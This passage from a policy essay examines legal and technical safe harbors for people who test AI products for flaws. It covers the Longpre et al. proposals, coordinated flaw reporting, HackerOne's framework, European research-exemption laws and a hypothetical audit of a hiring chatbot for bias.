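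Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, asked a range of companies for explicit permission to test their products, and examined whether the answer depended on what kind of researcher was asking. They also surveyed researchers about legal threats and how these affected their choices. Asking companies has an advantage over asking researchers, because a refusal leaves a record. But a company that refuses permission may still have no intention of suing, and cautious lawyers often advise clients not to answer at all.

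Surveys of active researchers miss the people whom the law has deterred most. Suppose 100 people consider testing a product, and fear of a lawsuit drives 40 of them into other work. A survey of people who test products can reach only the remaining 60. If six of those 60 have dropped a project out of the same fear, the survey will put the share deterred at 10%, although the law deterred 46% of the original 100.

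The bias can also run the other way. A survey that campaigners circulate will attract people with a grievance, and someone who gave up a difficult project may prefer to blame the law. Longpre et al. acknowledge selection bias in their own evidence, which came from informal discussions with colleagues and leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, couldn't get access or were too worried about liability to begin.

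Even a survey that counts abandoned projects may not show why people abandoned them. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 people who studied X. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, and most respondents feared a lawsuit. News outlets ran headlines saying that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. But many of those projects would probably have stopped even if X had never sued anyone, because that year X also ended researchers' free access to its data and began charging prices that few universities could pay.

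Fear can also alter a study without stopping it. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research the team knew of concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without an account that a company might close. Researchers might have preferred Llama anyway, because they can also look inside the model. Either way, products that people can test only through an account may get less scrutiny than their popularity warrants.

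Voatz, a smartphone voting app that West Virginia used in 2018, is a clearer example. The FBI had investigated an attempt to get into its systems, which CNN linked to students on an election-security course at the University of Michigan. When Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT studied the app in 2020, they avoided the company's servers for legal and ethical reasons and connected the app to a replacement they had built. They found that an attacker could see or change people's votes. Voatz dismissed the study partly because they hadn't used its real servers. A month later Trail of Bits, a security firm that Voatz had helped to hire, confirmed the findings with access to the company's code.

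## Safe-harbor proposals and what they would cover

A safe harbor is meant to let researchers like those who studied Voatz test the real system instead of a replica. A legal safe harbor protects them from lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbor protects their accounts and access. Researchers usually need both, because a company that offers only one can still lock them out halfway through a study or sue them over what they publish.

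### The 2024 proposal

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few of them had done much to keep that promise, according to a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

In March 2024, Longpre and his colleagues released their paper on safe harbors with an open letter, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed, according to Stanford HAI. In the letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the signatories asked companies to give legal protection to good-faith research on safety, security and trustworthiness, provided it follows established disclosure rules. They also asked companies to let independent reviewers judge researchers' applications for access, so that companies don't choose their own evaluators.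 The signatures show that many researchers wanted protection, but not that it would lead to more or better tests, and many of the signatories stood to benefit from it.

In the paper, Longpre and colleagues drafted promises that a company could copy into its own policy. For the legal safe harbor, the company would promise to:

- make no claim under Section 1201 over research that follows its disclosure policy;
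- treat that research as "authorized" under the CFAA;
- waive any terms of service that would forbid the research, for that purpose only;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action against her.

The proposed safe harbors would cover tests for any kind of flaw, including output that a company's usage policy prohibits. This is their main difference from the safe harbors some AI companies already offered, most of which covered only security flaws.

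The researcher would have duties too. She would test only the systems the company's policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If she came across such data by accident, she would have to stop, report it at once and delete her copies.

The condition Longpre and colleagues consider most important is that the company must not have sole discretion over whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company that thinks she broke the rules could still sue, and she would then have to justify her conduct in court. That is fairer than letting the company decide, but a doctoral student who is confident of winning may still be unable to pay for a lawyer.

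Courts are too slow to help a researcher who has lost an account, so the technical safe harbor needs someone else to decide whom it protects. One option is for universities, government bodies or non-profit groups to vouch for researchers. Each organisation would get its own access keys from the AI company, choose who could use them and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as a go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's data. But a company could limit its partners to a few friendly organisations, so the paper suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, should help choose them.

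The alternative is an appeals process. A researcher would register her project before starting, giving her institution, her timetable and the forbidden topics she planned to raise. If the company's monitoring flagged her account, staff would compare her activity with her registration. If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The paper suggests a decision within about 30 days.

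The proposal's legal safe harbor depends on what a researcher does, but its technical safe harbor depends a good deal on where the researcher works. Under the appeals scheme, the company could suspend anyone who hadn't registered, and one criterion for an exemption is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, is the only one of the paper's 23 authors listed without an affiliation, so his own project might not have qualified.

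Apart from OpenAI's early policy change, companies did little in response. In February 2025 Stanford HAI still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the paper's review of seven companies, so its report is not new evidence about 2025.

### One flaw in several products

A safe harbor protects the person who finds a flaw, but she still has to work out whom to tell. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, so if she tells only one company, others whose products have the same flaw may never hear about it.

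Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which has 34 authors. The second paper repeats the call for a safe harbor and adds three proposals. First, researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. For bad answers, the report should also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, to help the company tell a pattern from a single strange reply. Second, companies would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and let people submit them anonymously. Third, a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected company and decide how long to wait before telling the public.

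Longpre complained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that flaws tend either to disappear into a company's inbox or to appear on social media. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a safe harbor and called for better ways to tell all the affected parties about flaws. The endorsement is useful but not independent, since Rishi Bommasani worked on both the California report and the 2024 proposal.

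Some of this has since happened. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). That June, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presented a working system that can send one report to several companies, coordinators and public databases. Users can also download the finished report and send it themselves, in which case the system keeps no copy.

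Before building their own reporting form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report a flaw. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about some of these channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Companies also complained about imprecise reports. One that blames only "Claude" doesn't help Anthropic much, because the same model may behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside another company's product. The new form has six required questions and shows more only when earlier answers make them relevant.

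Sending a report to more companies warns more of them but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company that receives a report independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before there is a fix. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A coordination center would therefore have to choose recipients carefully, and for the most dangerous flaws it might do better to warn only the companies that can fix them quickly.

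### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. It had introduced a version for conventional security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in 2022. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

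HackerOne has a commercial interest in the framework because it sells AI red teaming, and researchers who feel safe send its customers more reports. People from HackerOne also helped write the 2025 paper that its guide now cites in support of the framework. This doesn't make the promises worthless, but HackerOne's statements about their success need outside evidence.

An organisation that adopts the HackerOne (2026) framework promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim against her. These promises cover only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

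HackerOne's customer guide contains some stronger points. Protection should apply without the researcher having to accept any terms first. An organisation should not decide on its own that she acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards because the two sides have fallen out. If they can't agree, they should look to best practices in security research, but the guide doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. HackerOne can drop a customer who treats researchers badly, as it did with Voatz in 2020, but this doesn't help a researcher who is already facing a lawsuit.

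The guide also says that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which products a bounty program covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot out of the program. Neither the guide nor the announcement promises that researchers will keep their accounts, so the framework provides a legal safe harbor but little or no technical one.

It is hard to find an AI company that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no adopters. In the version of Anthropic's bounty policy dated 7 May 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbor and the older safe harbor are both empty, although Anthropic had the older protection on a reporting program it has since closed (Anthropic, 2026). The empty field doesn't show that Anthropic refused the AI safe harbor, and the company may have adopted it later. OpenAI takes security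 reports through Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, and Google runs its own program, so neither has an obvious place to display HackerOne's badge.

Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its bounty policy, but it still reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether they acted in good faith, more than two years after Longpre and colleagues objected to those words. Its program excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. Researchers must also wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone else about a flaw, and the policy sets no deadline of its own for providing it. But Anthropic says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies, as the 2025 paper recommended.

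HackerOne describes its older safe harbor as widely adopted. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the maker of an automated hacking tool, found it on 171 of the 590 programs it counted on the platform, or 29%. That is fairly low, given that HackerOne has offered the safe harbor since 2022 and now turns it on by default for new programs. Customers must opt in to the AI version, so its adoption will probably be slower.

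pwnkit also sorted the programs by what they said about automated testing. It found 131 that banned it, 198 that discouraged or limited it, 259 that didn't mention it and only two that clearly allowed it. A computer did the sorting by searching for certain words, so the numbers are rough. But a bias study may need thousands of questions, and a safe harbor isn't much use to a researcher who has to type them all by hand.

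### Laws that protect researchers

A company can't make promises on a prosecutor's behalf, and Longpre and colleagues accept that protection from criminal charges may need legislation. A few European countries have tried such legislation.

In February 2023 Belgium began allowing people to look for security flaws in Belgian organisations' systems without asking first. A 2024 law now sets the conditions. Researchers must not intend fraud or harm, and may do only what is necessary to confirm a flaw. They must send a short notice to the organisation and to the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They still need prior consent to test the systems of bodies such as the intelligence services and the military.

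Belgian researchers also need the cybersecurity centre's consent before they publish. This rule is sensible for an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's systems, but it would be awkward for a group like the CCC. To publish its analysis of police spyware, the CCC would have needed permission from one part of the government to release findings that could embarrass another.

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025, as part of a decree on network security that took effect the following April. The law now exempts researchers from punishment if they aim only to find flaws and improve security by reporting them, and if they earn nothing from it beyond their normal pay. They must immediately report any flaws to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The law bans methods including phishing, stealing passwords and overloading a service. Researchers must delete any data they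 obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and makes no allowance for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws and who meet certain safeguards. A defence would be much better than nothing, but it is weaker than an exemption because the researcher may have to prove it after the police have taken her computers.

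Germany's justice ministry published a draft reform in November 2024. Access to data would no longer have counted as unauthorised if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to somebody who could deal with it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The programmer in the Modern Solution case might have been acquitted under this rule, though he would have had to persuade the court that he needed to open the database to confirm the problem. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

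All four measures concern security flaws, so they would give little help to someone who wants to show that a chatbot is unfair to women. The American charging policy and copyright exemption have the same limitation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30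 business days.

The code therefore combines both kinds of safe harbor with a deadline. None of the American companies' policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed did so. Its weakness is its narrow reach. The company selects the evaluators by its own published criteria, and their work must concern "systemic" risks, mainly weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

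### A hiring chatbot with two companies behind it

Many AI products involve more than one company, which makes it harder to tell whose safe-harbor promise a researcher needs. Suppose an American supermarket chain uses a chatbot to decide which job applicants to interview, and the chatbot runs on a language model that the chain rents from an AI company. A sociologist suspects that the chatbot turns down women more often than equally qualified men.

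If the chatbot invites 30% of men and 27% of women, she needs about 3,550 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She writes a program that submits 7,100 fictitious applications through Fernhill's website. She also opens an account with Corvid and gives the same applications directly to its model, to find out whether the bias comes from the model or from Fernhill's instructions to it.

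Fernhill could sue her for breaking its website's terms, which forbid false applications and automated submissions. Only a promise from Fernhill not to sue would prevent this. Corvid's promise would cover the tests she ran through her own Corvid account, and perhaps nothing else. If Fernhill used HackerOne's wording, it is unclear how much its promise would cover, because Fernhill controls the chatbot but not the model inside it.

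Criminal charges against the researcher are unlikely. Under existing Justice Department policy, fictional accounts on hiring websites aren't enough for a federal case. Longpre and colleagues describe their legal safe harbor as protection from civil liability only, but their wording would also help her against prosecutors. The crime is access without authorization, which would be hard to prove if both companies had authorized her in writing. State prosecutors could still look for another charge, and no company can authorize output that is itself illegal. A tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime, whatever her purpose. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave any guidance on such material.

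Section 1201 probably doesn't matter here, since she uses an ordinary form and a valid login and bypasses no lock. It might matter a great deal if she broke encryption to read Fernhill's instructions. A waiver would then have to come from whoever owned the copyright in the locked software, which could be a third company that sold Fernhill part of the system.

Corvid is most likely to act by closing her account, because its monitoring flags the thousands of nearly identical job applications arriving overnight as spam. A legal safe harbor would not protect her from this. A technical one would let her register the study beforehand, or appeal the closure and get her account back. Fernhill could also block her program, so she would need a technical safe harbor from Fernhill too.

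| Risk to the sociologist | What would remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill sues | Legal safe harbor from Fernhill | A dispute over whether she kept to the conditions |
| Corvid sues | Legal safe harbor from Corvid | The same |
| Prosecution | A law that covers bias research | Charges over illegal output, unless the law covers that too |
| Claim under Section 1201 | Waiver from the copyright owner, if she bypasses a lock | A claim from another software supplier |
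| Corvid closes her account | Technical safe harbor from Corvid | Corvid changes the model while she appeals |
| Fernhill blocks her applications | Technical safe harbor from Fernhill | Fernhill recognises her test and treats it differently |

She would therefore need four separate promises from two companies, and most real companies in Fernhill's position have probably never thought about making them. A supermarket has no AI safety team or bug bounty. If she could get only one promise, a legal safe harbor from Fernhill would probably help her most, because Fernhill's chatbot decides who gets an interview.

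### Misuse, third parties and repairs

AI companies' main objection to safe harbors is that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure rules, so anyone who misuses the model gets none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise rejects blanket immunity and would require researchers to show, in a dispute, that they met the conditions.

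This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor. A company can still sue a fraudster who posed as a researcher, and the threat of a contract claim rarely deters criminals. It works less well for the technical safe harbor, because companies close accounts to stop misuse while it is happening. If Corvid has to wait for a reviewer before suspending someone who is asking for help with a poison, the review comes too late. Corvid could reasonably suspend the account first and let the user appeal, as long as the appeal was quick and someone outside the company decided it. For the most dangerous subjects, it could require researchers to register in advance. A bias study doesn't carry the same risk, so there is little reason to make the sociologist wait.

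Longpre and colleagues admit that they hadn't engaged thoroughly with the arguments against their proposal, and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

Companies may also object to losing control over what counts as good faith, because they have the server logs and know better than a judge what their systems looked like at the time. But they can show those logs to an outside reviewer. If a company keeps the final decision, its promise is least reliable when the findings are most embarrassing, which is when the researcher needs it.

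People who never made any promise are harder to deal with. If the sociologist's study revealed real applicants' details, those applicants could complain about her, whatever Fernhill had agreed to. The bounty rules of GitHub, which hosts software projects, partly solve this problem. Before GitHub passes the substance of a report to another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only if she agrees in writing. If Fernhill did the same, it would get Corvid's promise before Corvid learned about the study. This works only if the researcher reports to Fernhill first and Corvid wants the information enough to agree.

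None of these promises requires anyone to fix the problems a researcher finds. The sociologist could have every protection in the table and publish a careful study, and Fernhill could still keep using the chatbot. Fernhill might also have a reasonable defense. Under an old American rule of thumb, a hiring process looks suspicious if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and 27% is nine-tenths of 30%, which is above that threshold. The study would at least give rejected applicants some evidence to take to a lawyer, and discrimination law can force changes that a disclosure policy can't.

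Supporters of a safe harbor could also ask companies that promise not to sue to publish their response to each report within 90 days, even if they plan to do nothing. The Disclosure Coordination Center in the 2025 proposal would keep a public record of known flaws and of what developers did about them. Neither measure would force a company to fix a flaw, but the public record would show which companies regularly ignored reports.

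### Testing the proposals

Because companies adopt safe harbors at different times, researchers should be able to test whether safe harbors work by comparing companies that have one with similar companies that don't. Suppose that outsiders sent a group of companies 40 valid reports about their AI products in the year before they adopted a safe harbor and 70 in the year after. If similar companies without one went from 40 to 60 over the same period, the safe harbor accounts for at most about 10 of the 30 additional reports. The other 20 would have come anyway, perhaps because researchers had better tools, but a before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would attribute them to the safe harbor.

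Even those 10 are doubtful, since companies that adopt a safe harbor may already be friendlier to researchers, or may raise their bounties at the same time. HackerOne could deal with this by encouraging a random half of its customers with AI products to adopt the AI safe harbor this year, and the other half next year. Comparing everyone in the two groups, whether or not they took the advice, would give a fair estimate. Somebody other than HackerOne should do the analysis.

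A study of safe harbors should measure more than the number of reports, because a safe harbor could double that number by attracting worthless ones, which maintainers already receive in abundance. The study should also count published tests of harmful output and bias, and track how many of the reported flaws companies repaired and how long the repairs took. For a technical safe harbor, it should count how many researchers' accounts were suspended and how many were restored in time for the researchers to finish their work. To test the objection about misuse, companies would have to record how often people who claimed protection turned out to be doing harm.

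National laws allow a similar comparison. Belgium's cybersecurity centre has received reports under the country's law since 2023, so it could compare their number with those from earlier years and from a neighbouring country whose law didn't change. A rise alone wouldn't show that people were doing more research, because the law also requires them to send the centre reports that they might previously have sent only to the affected organisation. Interviews with researchers who had found flaws before 2023 would help show whether research had increased or only reporting to the centre.

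The most useful figure would be the number of tests that researchers planned and then gave up. The registration scheme in the 2024 proposal could provide it as a by-product, because a study that is registered but never finished leaves a record. Somebody could then ask the researcher whether she stopped because she was afraid of a lawsuit, lost her account or ran out of money.
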